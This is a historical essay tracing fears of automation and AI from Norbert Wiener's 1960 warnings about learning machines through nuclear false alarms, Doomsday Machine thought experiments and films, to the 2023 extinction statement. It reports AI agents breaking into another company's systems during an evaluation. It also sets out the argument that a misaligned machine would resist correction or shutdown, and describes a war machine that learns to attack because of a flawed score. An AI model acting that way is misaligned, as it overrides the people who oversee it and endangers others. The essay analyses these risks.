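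Wiener expected automation to lead to car assembly lines without workers, and to a crisis within ten to twenty years. If a war took workers into the armed forces and industry replaced them with machines, he thought mass unemployment could follow within two years.

A large corporation had just asked Wiener for advice on making such controls, and he had refused. But he had learned from the missile affair that refusing was not enough, because other people would soon have the same ideas. He therefore proposed to Reuther that the union either help to produce the machines itself and keep the profits for workers, or try to suppress the technology altogether. He promised to support either course without payment.

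*Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, an online assessment of his forecasts, says that Wiener's approaches to the unions never led to the joint planning he wanted. Walter Reuther, president of the United Auto Workers, did take automation seriously. According to The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020), he bargained for a guaranteed annual wage, which would give employers less reason to replace men with machines. Some economists and officials blamed unemployment on weak demand, which government spending could raise, while others blamed automation itself. Reuther at first took a position between these views, but moved towards the second as factory jobs disappeared, calling for retraining and aid to the worst-hit towns.

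Wiener presented his case to the public in 1950 in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, where he predicted an "abrupt and final cessation of the demand" for purely repetitive factory labour. The *Brooklyn Daily Eagle*'s report on the book, reprinted on the blog Afflictor, began, "If Russia doesn't ruin us the robots will." This meant economic ruin, as Wiener said that misuse of the new machines could make the depression of the 1930s look like a "pleasant joke". He also thought they might bring everyone more leisure, "assuming that humanity survives long enough". That remark probably refers to war, since he described the danger from the machines themselves as unemployment.

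Business audiences listened to Wiener. Time's *Come the Revolution* describes a dinner where he addressed a society of managers. Another speaker, Luther Gulick, predicted that machines would replace 7.5 million workers in ten years and could do the work of 78.4 per cent of the men in larger factories. A manager from Remington Rand replied that the company's UNIVAC computer, which could calculate the pay of 10,000 employees in 40 minutes, was no Frankenstein's monster, because people had always adopted new tools gradually.

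The manager was closer to the truth about the 1950s. In a 1961 government study of 20 companies, only nine of the 2,800 employees affected by a new computer lost their jobs. Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains*, which reports the study, cautions that firms also moved people to other departments and waited for women to leave when they married or became pregnant. Factories were slow to automate partly because engineers had underestimated how much even simple jobs depend on eyesight. Wiener predicted the direction of change more accurately than its timing. *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* reports that more than a million American factory workers, including 160,000 members of Reuther's union, lost their jobs in a first wave of automation that began in the 1960s. It also finds that automation has not raised unemployment nearly as much over the long run.

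### What the public feared from "electronic brains"

Most Americans first heard of electronic computers in February 1946, when the Army showed ENIAC to reporters. In *ENIAC*, Martin (1995) studied 43 newspaper articles and five journal articles from the following months. Headline writers called the machine a "magic brain", a "wonder brain" and a "robot", and the *Los Alamos Times* called it a "mathematical Frankenstein". The inventors objected. John Mauchly, one of the two engineers who had led the project, explained that ENIAC spared scientists long calculations but did not replace original thought.

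These nicknames were mostly admiring, and they show what editors printed rather than what readers believed. More worried articles followed. In 1949 the computer consultant Edmund Berkeley published *Giant Brains*, the first popular book on the subject, and the next year *Time* ran a cover story with the question "Can Man Build a Superman?" Ensmenger (2010) finds hints in such coverage of unease about machines taking over work that people had thought safe from mechanisation.

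The Saturday Evening Post published *You're Not Very Smart After All* on 18 February 1950, eight days before Szilard described the cobalt bomb on the radio. The article opened with the claim that computers had more power for good or evil than nuclear fission. However, it contained no warning like Szilard's, and the dangers it described were lost jobs, rigged markets and dictators who could control an economy more efficiently than Hitler had.

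The *Post* also exaggerated Wiener's war work, reporting that mathematicians had analysed the escape tactics of thousands of fighter pilots and built the results into gunsights. Wiener's final comparisons relied on two test flights, and the officials who circulated his reports wrote that the method had not proved to be of practical importance.

A separate worry was whether thinking was unique to humans, and computer builders disagreed about it. Howard Aiken of Harvard said his machines "can't think any more than a stone". Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories thought people would have to either accept that machines might think or narrow their idea of thinking. The question concerned pride and definitions as much as danger, but it also affected office workers, because many of them earned a living by remembering and calculating.

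In the play *Desk Set* and its 1957 film adaptation, an engineer installs a computer in the research department of a television network, and the staff fear for their jobs. In the film, the computer mistakenly issues dismissal notices to all of them, as well as to the head of the network and the engineer, who is not on the payroll. Mangrum says in *What if computer history were a romantic comedy?* that the speed and accuracy that made computers useful to business also made them look like a threat to professional workers. Computer makers took this fear seriously enough to run a publicity campaign and testify before Congress.

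GovAI's *Trend across time* dates American survey questions about workplace automation to the 1950s, but figures from that decade are hard to find. A 1963 survey asked people whether "electronic brain machines" were strange and frightening and whether they could be smarter than people, and Martin reports that a significant number agreed with statements of this kind. But in a 1965 Harris poll, only 8 per cent said they felt threatened by automation at work, and more than three in four thought it would make no difference to them, according to Marist Poll's *Time Machine*. Cartoonists and columnists may therefore have worried more than most workers.

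None of these surveys seems to have included a question about computers wiping out humanity. Pollsters tend to ask about subjects already in the news, so the omission is modest evidence that few people were discussing the idea. Together with the press coverage, it suggests that people worried most about their jobs, then about human uniqueness, and rarely discussed extinction.

### The argument of 1960

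As late as 1952, Wiener wrote that machines posed no danger from any will of their own. By the end of the decade he was more worried, citing a program that played draughts as new evidence. He presented his argument at a scientific meeting in Chicago in December 1959 and published it in *Science* the following May.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) wrote that he thought learning machines had disproved the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. Turing had traced this belief to Ada Lovelace, and many people took it to mean that a machine must always remain under human control.

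A simple game-playing program gives fixed weights to factors such as the value of the pieces and their freedom to move. In the Los Alamos chess program, a pawn was worth eight points and a legal move one, so a line of play that won a pawn but lost five legal moves scored 8 − 5 = 3. A learning program reviews its past games and changes the weights to fit those it won. If such a program raised the value of a legal move to two points, the same line would score 8 − 10 = −2, and the program would avoid it, although nobody programmed it to. A programmer who knew only the original weights would expect the opposite.

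Wiener reported that draughts programs could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He accepted that people could probably understand any part of a machine's behaviour eventually, but said this might take them years, while the machine might finish its task in minutes.

He then turned to speed, noting that a driver who reacts too slowly may hit a wall before the brakes can help. A switch that turns a machine off is likewise useful only if people know when to use it. Wiener compared this with ataxia, a disorder in which a patient's muscles work but the patient cannot sense their position and so cannot stand. On this view, a human supervisor is part of a feedback loop, which fails if information arrives too late. Turing's suggestion of cutting off the electricity at crucial moments depends on someone recognising those moments.

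Wiener's argument ended with the danger of giving machines the wrong goals. He imagined an automatic bottle factory set to maximize output, which bankrupts its owner by making more bottles than he can sell. He also used two stories about wishes and commands that go wrong. In the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy orders a broom to carry water and nearly drowns because he cannot stop it. In "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a fast machine once it has started, they must check beforehand that its goal is "the purpose which we really desire".

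Wiener's own predictor had a small version of this problem, though the article does not mention it. He wanted hits but could not base the mathematics on them, so he designed the method to minimise the average squared error instead. He knew this was a poor substitute, since a shell that misses by a mile is no worse than one that misses by 100 yards. On test flight 304, in December 1942, his method had a slightly smaller squared error than the simple rule but fewer hits, 48 against 53.

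The worst case Wiener described was a learning machine that decides when to launch a nuclear attack. He thought it quite likely that someone would build one, and that non-learning machines were probably already in use in this field. SAGE was by then tracking aircraft, though officers still decided whether to attack. Nobody could train a learning machine on real nuclear wars, because enough of them to learn from "would probably see humanity already wiped out". Its designers would have to use war games, and a game's scoring might not match what their country wanted.

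If the designers of a war machine give it two points for each enemy city destroyed and take away one for each of their own lost, a machine that keeps the peace scores nothing. One that destroys 100 enemy cities and loses 90 scores 200 − 90 = 110, so it learns to attack. Wiener described the result as a "nominal victory on points" that sacrificed everything the country cared about, even its survival.

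Wiener's example involves both nuclear war and an intelligent machine, but he gave them different roles. The machine chooses a disastrous policy while following its instructions, and the bombs do the killing. He mentioned the end of humanity only to explain why the machine could not learn from real wars. A later online post, *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, notes a "strong overlap" with modern discussions of AI risk. Wiener's concern about machines' goals does overlap with those discussions, but he did not argue, as Good did, that machines would design ever better machines, and he thought the brain would stay superior at some level for a long time.

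The argument is strongest when the machine is unpredictable, fast and badly instructed. People can correct a bad goal if the machine is slow, or find the mistake beforehand if they can predict what it will do. The bottle factory is therefore a weak example, since an owner who counted his stock once a week would have months to stop production. In the nuclear case, people might have minutes, and they could not undo the result. Wiener offered no method for specifying a goal correctly. He wanted people's understanding of their machines to keep pace with the machines' performance, and he warned scientists not to assume that using new powers faster was always better.

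### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the best-known of the draughts programs that learned, answered Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. Any intentions it appears to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by following the programmer's rules. Samuel thought that anyone who disagreed must either believe in magic or believe that human will is an illusion.

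Samuel's description of his own program was correct. He had written the rule for adjusting the weights, and past games supplied the rest. But a programmer can write a rule without foreseeing its results, which is all that Wiener's point about surprise requires. Denying that a machine has a will also does not address the problem of speed.

Samuel's reply is weakest on goals. The war machine in Wiener's example obeys its designers, and their country is destroyed because they asked for the wrong thing. Samuel's idea of subsidiary intentions even helps to explain how this could happen. If the stated goal is a high score, destroying cities becomes a means to it. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a security evaluation in July 2026, which supports Wiener's view that machines can act against their developers' wishes whether or not they have wills of their own.

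Samuel had a better case against another part of the article. Wiener compared intelligent machines to clever Greek slaves who came to dominate their Roman masters, and said that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. Slaves resist because they have interests of their own, and Wiener gave no reason to expect a machine to have any. The comparison also made it easy to read the whole article as a prediction of revolt, though his argument about goals did not depend on one.

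Many people who worked with computers shared Samuel's view. In the abstract of *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he wrote that AI was "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Burck (1964) likewise explained in the *Fortune* article *Will the Computer Outwit Man?* that people still had to tell a computer what to do and how to do it. Wiener himself blamed people more than machines. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he agreed that computers might someday get the upper hand, but said the danger was essentially "intellectual laziness".

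Samuel (1981) returned to the dispute long after Wiener's death in 1964, in draft comments on one of Wiener's papers. He called Wiener's later fear of automation an "almost paranoid obsession" and considered it largely unjustified. But he accepted Wiener's 1952 view that the dangers of machines were those of "our own stupidities and shortcomings". A war machine with a badly chosen scoring rule would fit that description, so the two men disagreed less about what could go wrong than about how likely it was and whether to blame the computer.

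## Computers in nuclear warning systems, and the films and novels about them

In June 1960, a month after Wiener's article on learning war machines appeared in *Science*, Herman Kahn described a computer designed to end the human race. Kahn, the RAND strategist who argued that a country could survive a nuclear war, called it the Doomsday Machine and used it as a thought experiment about deterrence. By then, the American armed forces were using real computers to help judge whether an attack was under way.

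### Kahn's Doomsday Machine

Kahn set out the design in *On Thermonuclear War*, in a chapter that Air Force Magazine excerpted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). A device that could kill everyone on Earth would sit thousands of feet underground, out of an enemy's reach. Hundreds of sensors across the United States would detect nuclear explosions and report them to a computer, which would set off the device if it counted, say, five. Kahn supposed that the system might cost $10 billion.

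Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect unacceptable losses. An ordinary threat to retaliate is weak because, once bombs had destroyed American cities, a president would gain little by killing millions of Russians. A Soviet leader might therefore gamble that he wouldn't. The Doomsday Machine removes that gamble because nobody has to decide whether to retaliate. Kahn wanted a deterrent to have six qualities, which the Hudson Institute lists as frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents and controllable. The machine does very well on the first four. On accidents, Kahn noted that coding errors would be an important problem.

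He rejected the machine mainly because nobody could control it. Even if it made war less likely, he wrote, "one must still examine the consequences of a failure". Suppose, with invented figures, that ordinary forces leave a 1 in 100 chance each year of a war that kills 200 million people. The machine cuts the chance to 1 in 1,000, but any war would then kill all 3 billion people alive in 1960. Average deaths rise from 2 million a year to 3 million, even before counting the risk that the machine goes off by mistake.

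Kahn also imagined a version that would punish lesser offences. The United States would publish a list of acts forbidden to the Soviet Union and feed the computer information about world affairs, and the computer would blow up the world at the first violation. He expected the Soviet Union to quickly build a machine and publish a list of its own, and the first rule on each list would probably forbid the other side's machine.

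He had worried that some colonel would take the idea as a proposal, but everyone he discussed it with thought it unacceptable. He was mainly arguing against a milder arrangement he called the Homicide Pact, in which any attack automatically leads to the destruction of both countries. He thought the pact had many of the same faults and was more dangerous because some people no longer found it bizarre.

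### Four false alarms

In a real warning system, sensors look for missiles, computers process and pass on the data, and officers judge what it means. The best-known false alarms began in different parts of this chain:

| Date | What the system reported | Where the error lay | Duration | Why people dismissed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 October 1960 | A massive Soviet missile attack | Design: nobody had allowed for radar echoes from the moon | Perhaps 15 to 20 minutes | The system predicted no points of impact |
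| 9 November 1979 | A large Soviet missile attack | Testing: simulated data reached the live displays | About 6 minutes | Satellites showed no missiles |
| 3 and 6 June 1980 | From 2 to more than 2,000 Soviet missiles | Computer hardware: a faulty chip | 32 and 17 minutes | Sensors showed nothing, and the numbers made no sense |
| 26 September 1983 | Five American missiles | Sensor: a satellite mistook sunlight for missile engines | About 20 minutes | The duty officer doubted that an attack would be so small |

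In October 1960, the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System had just begun work at Thule in Greenland when its radar picked up echoes from the moon. A radar judges an object's distance by how long a pulse takes to return. The moon's echoes took 2.6 seconds, by which time the radar had sent out many more pulses, so the echoes looked like quick ones from something much closer. According to Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, the project's manager, Brainerd Holmes, worked this out when somebody telephoned him at home and described the signals.

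*Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987) reports that the system put the certainty of an attack at 99.9 per cent, even though no part of the radar had broken. The error occurred because nobody had thought about the moon when specifying how the system should behave.

Accounts differ on how alarmed people were. *BMEWS* (McManus, 1996), a memoir by a former Thule technician, describes thousands of warnings and says the doors of the command centre in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, stayed shut for hours. The detail about the doors must be wrong, since the mountain complex did not open until 1966. *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise* says checking the warning took 15 to 20 minutes. The North American air defence command (NORAD) and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, treated the warning as false. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev,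 was in New York at the time, which made an attack on the United States even less plausible.

In November 1979, NORAD was testing software on its live warning computers when a simulated attack somehow reached the regular displays. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the fault. The popular explanation, which the Union of Concerned Scientists repeats, is that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, calls this a distortion.

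Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, but the president was not aboard. NORAD had already asked for a separate computer for tests, but the request failed for lack of money. Afterwards the Air Force installed one for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO). The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to President Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

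NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to test the lines. The messages had the same format as real attack warnings, with zeros for the number of missiles. In June 1980, a faulty chip worth 46 cents began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random, so that 000 might become 002 or 200. NORAD's own screens got their data by another route and showed no missiles, and its officers could not see what the other command posts were receiving.

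On 3 June the crews of about 100 B-52 bombers started their engines, and a command aircraft took off in Hawaii. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), reports that officers recognised the error within minutes because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the pattern of launches was illogical, and the command posts were seeing different numbers. Borning says the alert lasted 3 minutes and 12 seconds, but the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) puts it at about 32 minutes. The latter is the better source, a memorandum that Defense Secretary Harold Brown sent to Carter within days. NORAD then ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and so another false alert followed on 6 June.

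A call from his assistant, William Odom, woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, probably on that first night in June. In a second call, Brzezinski heard that 2,200 missiles were on their way. He was a minute from telephoning the president when Odom rang again to say that other systems showed no launches. The 2012 collection dates the calls to November 1979, while the Arms Control Association dates them to 3 June 1980. The June date fits a call that woke him, since that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington. Odom described that night's conference call as "eerie" in a note that the National Security Archive has also published.

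In September 1983, the Soviet Union had just put a new satellite warning system into service. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that, unlike the American satellites, the Soviet ones looked towards the edge of the Earth, where a missile's flame would stand out against black space. One night that month, the sun lit high clouds at an angle that made them resemble flames. A siren sounded, and the word "launch" appeared on a screen in front of the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov.

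Petrov reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches, so he reported a false alarm. By his own account, 23 minutes passed before he could be sure. He could not have launched anything himself, and we do not know what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack.

Better hardware would have prevented only one of the four false alarms, that of June 1980, when a computer component failed. In 1960 and 1983 the computers processed misleading signals as designed, and the 1979 alarm began with a decision to run tests on live equipment.

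### How close the alarms came to war

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had been nowhere near war in June 1980, because starting a bomber's engines is many steps away from an attack. American officers also dealt with doubtful signals routinely, holding 78 conferences to assess possible threats in 1979. None of the alarms up to mid-1980 led to the highest-level conference, which would have included the president. In 1985, however, the GAO testified to Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

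The senators were probably right about that week in June, but it was a calm one. Borning describes a night in November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, when American commanders heard of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there and a Soviet fleet on the move. The jets turned out to be swans, the fighters were an escort for the Syrian president, the bomber had mechanical trouble and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise. In a crisis like that, a false missile warning would have seemed to confirm the other reports, and officers would have been slower to dismiss it.

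### Who does the killing in the films and novels

In the two best-known nuclear films of 1964, machines help to cause the disaster but have no aims of their own. *Fail-Safe*, based on a 1962 novel by Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler, begins with an electronic fault that sends American bombers an order to attack. Their crews, trained to ignore any later change of orders given by voice, destroy Moscow. The American president then orders the bombing of New York to convince the Soviet leader that the attack was an accident and prevent a full war.

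In Stanley Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove*, a deranged general orders a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, which has built a Doomsday Machine that uses cobalt and goes off when a bomb lands. The machine works perfectly, so the fault lies with the people who built it and kept it secret, since it could deter nobody unless the enemy knew about it. The film damaged Kahn's reputation, and a reviewer in The New York Review of Books wrote, "He is Dr. Strangelove," although Kahn had argued against such a machine.

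A computer had already been the villain in *The Invisible Boy* (1957), a family film in which it plots to rule the world. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) calls it arguably the first film to combine AI with nuclear weapons. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), filmed in 1970, the American government gives a computer sole control of its missiles to remove human error and emotion. The computer links up with its Soviet counterpart, demands obedience and fires missiles when people resist. It kills deliberately, but it wants to govern humanity rather than exterminate it.

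In *The Terminator* (1984), a defence computer called Skynet decides that all people are a threat and starts a nuclear war to exterminate them. Its robots then hunt the survivors. When Good mentioned extermination in 1958, he did not say how it might happen. The film's method was nuclear war, which audiences already feared.

*WarGames*, released the year before, does not fit a steady shift from stories about human folly to stories about evil machines. It opens with a test in which some missile officers refuse to turn their keys, so officials hand the job to a computer. A teenager breaks into the system, thinking it belongs to a games company, and starts a game called Global Thermonuclear War. The computer cannot tell the game from reality. It shows NORAD a simulated Soviet attack, much as had really happened in November 1979, and tries to launch the missiles. It stops before anyone dies because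 it plays through every version of the war and learns that neither side can win. Of these stories, it is the closest to Wiener's example of a war machine trained on games.

In all five later stories, the computer is dangerous because somebody has connected it to nuclear weapons. By the mid-1980s, millions of people knew a story in which the two technologies formed a single threat. Ticket sales are evidence that audiences enjoyed the idea, but not that they expected it to happen.

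The documented effect of *WarGames* on policy concerned hacking rather than nuclear warning systems. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, President Reagan watched the film in June 1983 and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether someone could really break into military computers. Vessey reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive giving the National Security Agency a leading role in the security of government computers. A House committee also cited the film in its report on the first federal computer-crime law. Writers also used the film's plot to introduce the real alarms, as Campbell (1985) did in *Nuclear War and Computer-Generated Nuclear Alerts*.

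### Computer scientists against automatic launch

The false alarms mattered more if a country planned to launch on warning, which means firing its missiles when sensors report an attack, before the enemy's warheads land. This policy became more appealing as missiles became accurate enough to destroy other missiles in their underground silos. A missile took about 30 minutes to fly between the two countries, and less if a submarine fired it from nearby.

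The physicist Richard Garwin proposed a limited form of launch on warning. If satellites detected a massive attack, the United States would launch about 50 unarmed missiles, then arm them in flight with a coded signal. He calculated that the risk of random noise matching the code would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second. Borning accepted the arithmetic but called it most misleading because it left out everything else that might go wrong. The plan relied on satellites without radar confirmation, and Soviet officers who saw 50 missiles coming could not know that they were unarmed.

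According to an online edition of the study, Borning did this work with Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility. The group grew out of discussions among researchers in Palo Alto, California, in 1981 and became a formal organisation in 1983. Its members opposed launch on warning and doubted that anyone could write reliable software for the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's planned missile shield. Borning's main argument was that programmers find mistakes like the one about the moon by using a system in real conditions, and nobody can test a system that way for a nuclear war.

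These experts feared that computers would fail or would faithfully carry out incomplete instructions. Their case did not depend on a machine having intentions, as Skynet does. Science for the People's *'Launch On Warning'* quotes Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, who had also warned against the policy in 1969 because of false alarms. One opponent sued the defense secretary, arguing that such short warning times took the decision away from the president and Congress. The campaign probably did not change American plans much, since the armed forces kept launch on warning as an option.

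The Soviet Union went further in the 1980s by developing Perimeter, a system for retaliating even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. If sensors detected nuclear explosions and communication with the leadership failed, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would broadcast firing orders to the remaining missiles. Perimeter resembled the Doomsday Machine in its purpose and, like the one in *Dr. Strangelove*, was secret. But it was meant to destroy an enemy rather than the world, and people still had to launch the rockets.

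### The argument in 2026

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement, with no way to verify that either side keeps to it. An American defence law for 2025 also calls for human control.

AI Frontiers argues that such promises were easy to make because no leader would want to hand over the most important decision of their life. It adds that AI systems are too easy to fool and that there is no data from real nuclear wars to train them on. It therefore thinks governments are unlikely to let a language model make that decision, and gives little weight to a King's College London study in which such models resorted to nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated crises. It expects AI to make war between people more likely by intensifying the arms race, misleading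 leaders and guiding weapons that could cut the time for a decision from 15–30 minutes to less than ten.

Others see more danger inside the nuclear forces. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a meeting of more than 60 specialists in February 2026. They noted that parts of the nuclear command system already use AI, and thought the risk depended on the task. They were less worried about using AI in weapons research than about using it to advise on a launch, which they thought could be extremely dangerous. One panellist pointed out that slow human communication can calm a crisis. The participants also saw possible benefits, such as better analysis of intelligence data.

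Both sides want people to make the final decision and worry about haste, so they disagree mostly about where to look for the risk. AI Frontiers is probably right that no president will soon let a language model launch missiles. Its claim that leaders would never give up control is less certain. Soviet leaders automated much of Perimeter because they feared losing the chance to retaliate, and shorter warning times would revive that fear.

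Human control of the launch decision does not protect against false information either. In June 1980 officers could compare the numbers on their screens with separate displays from the satellites and radars. Borning warned in 1987 that the armed forces wanted computers to merge data from many sensors into a single picture, which would leave people less time and opportunity to check it. If an AI system did the merging, an officer in Petrov's position might see only its conclusion.

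## The 2023 statement that ranked AI with nuclear war

In 1984, the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit used the example of nuclear war to argue that human extinction would be far worse than any disaster that left survivors. In 2002, Nick Bostrom listed both AI and nuclear war among the threats to humanity's future. In May 2023, the heads of three leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war.

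### From Parfit to *Superintelligence*

Philosophy Now's *What's The Worst That Could Happen* reprints the passage in which Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. Parfit thought the difference between the second and third was greater than the difference between the first and second, though he expected most people to believe the opposite. One per cent of the 1984 population of about 4.8 billion was 48 million people, but everyone who might live afterwards depended on their survival. If humanity lasted another million years, with five billion people living in each century, 50 trillion people would follow.

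The argument depends on counting people who do not exist yet, so someone who thinks only living people matter will find the last step small. For those who accept the argument, extinction is different in kind from even the worst post-war state in Herman Kahn's table.

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) named and widened this class. He sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are global and terminal, and he defined them as those whose outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

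By this definition, a humanity that survived but never developed further technology would have suffered an existential disaster. Some people might be content with that future, so the term reflects a particular view of what humanity should become.

Bostrom also listed ways intelligent life might end suddenly, in a rough order of probability that he offered only as a basis for discussion. He put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear holocaust second, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and somebody shuts it down third. "Badly programmed superintelligence" came fourth. His example was a machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem, turns the whole solar system into a calculating device, and kills the person who asked.

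He counted the first atomic test as the first human-made existential risk because some people had feared it would ignite the atmosphere. In his view, an outcome is a risk if people cannot rule it out with what they know at the time, even if it later proves impossible. But the Los Alamos physicists had ruled out ignition before the test in July 1945, so by his standard the risk had largely gone by then, at least for those who had seen the calculation.

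When Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, AI was his main subject. I. J. Good had predicted an intelligence explosion without explaining why the machines might harm anyone. Bostrom's book gave a reason, which Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out step by step:

1. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want, as Norbert Wiener had warned in 1960.
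2. Whatever a machine's final goal is, some intermediate goals will help it, such as staying switched on, gaining resources and keeping its goal unchanged.
3. A machine with a slightly wrong goal therefore has a reason to resist when people try to correct it.
4. If it has also become far more intelligent than people, it will probably succeed.

A machine meant to cure a disease, for example, cannot do so if somebody turns it off. It could therefore have a reason to prevent that without fearing death or hating anyone. This answers Arthur Samuel's objection that machines have no will. But the argument assumes a machine that pursues one goal persistently and plans far ahead, and having a reason to resist does not make it certain that the machine will resist. The last step of the argument also needs something like Good's intelligence explosion.

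### How old is the idea of extinction?

Historians disagree about when people first thought of human extinction. Thomas Moynihan, in *X-Risk*, traces the idea to the Enlightenment. He writes in *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* that it could not have existed until a few centuries ago. People had long expected the end of the world, but in religious prophecy that end had a purpose, such as a final judgement. To imagine extinction, they had to accept that the universe could carry on without humanity and that nothing would bring it back.

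Émile Torres's *Human Extinction* (2024) begins much earlier, with the Greek philosophers before Socrates, some of whom described humans vanishing and reappearing as the cosmos went through cycles. Torres argues that Christianity later made extinction almost unthinkable. Extinction became a scientific prospect in the 1850s, when physicists concluded that the Earth must eventually grow too cold for life. In Torres's account, people did not see extinction as something they might soon cause themselves until the mid-1950s, after the Castle Bravo test.

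The two historians disagree partly because they define the idea differently. Torres can count a disappearance that nature later reverses as an early version of it, but Moynihan considers finality essential. For the atomic age, Torres's chronology fits the evidence well. The scientists who campaigned in 1945 warned mostly about the end of civilisation, and Bertrand Russell's warning about the end of the species came after the Bravo test.

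Moynihan also denies that existential risk is just a religious prophecy in secular form. His view conflicts with Spencer Weart's, which traced fear of the bomb to old stories about the destruction of the world. Those stories may still explain why the idea of existential risk was so frightening, even if the idea had a separate origin.

### Twenty-two words

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement is one sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." In a short preamble, the organisers said they wanted to help experts voice such concerns and see how many others shared them.

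The Russell–Einstein Manifesto, an obvious model for a warning by scientists, argued that fallout from a nuclear war could cause human extinction and asked governments to give up war. The one-sentence 2023 statement gives no argument, probability, date or remedy beyond making the risk a priority, so people who disagreed about all of these could sign it. Two months earlier, no head of a major AI company had supported an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development.

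The sentence compares priorities, so someone could sign it while believing that extinction from AI was much less likely than nuclear war. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further and described the risk as "on scale with nuclear war".

Hundreds of people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI. The company heads Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed. So did Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, although their textbook had questioned whether an intelligence explosion would continue without limit. Meta's leaders did not sign, and DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted the absence of the company's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, who had shared a major computing prize with Hinton and Bengio.

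Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said that people needed to have the conversations nuclear scientists had held before the atomic bomb existed. Most of those scientists were less far-sighted than this suggests. Leo Szilard did try to keep fission research secret, and Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt during the war to consider international control, but most of the scientists' public campaign began after Hiroshima.

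Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, said his government was looking at the statement "very carefully". That November, he held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had worked. The Center for AI Safety pointed out in its newsletter that the White House press secretary had laughed at a question about extinction from AI a few months earlier, but that a new federal research plan called for work on existential risk. The plan came out a week before the statement, so officials had already begun to change their minds.

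Other people distrusted the signatories. The linguist Emily Bender called the list a "wall of shame", according to AIwire's *AI Researchers Issue Warning* (2023). The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) reported that the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz suspected a link between the statement and the companies' requests for regulation. Social media firms had earlier asked for rules and then helped to write them.

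### How likely is extinction from AI or nuclear war?

Few surveys have asked the same people about extinction from both causes. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom informally polled participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, published his own estimates in *The Precipice* (2020). In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting political and economic events, and 80 experts, most of them specialists in a particular danger. Extinction in the tournament meant that fewer than 5,000 people survived.

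| Who gave the estimate | Outcome | From AI | From nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference participants, 2008 (median) | Extinction by 2100 | 5% | 1% |
| Toby Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 10% | 0.1% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 (median) | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.074% |
| Experts on each danger, 2022 (median) | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.55% |

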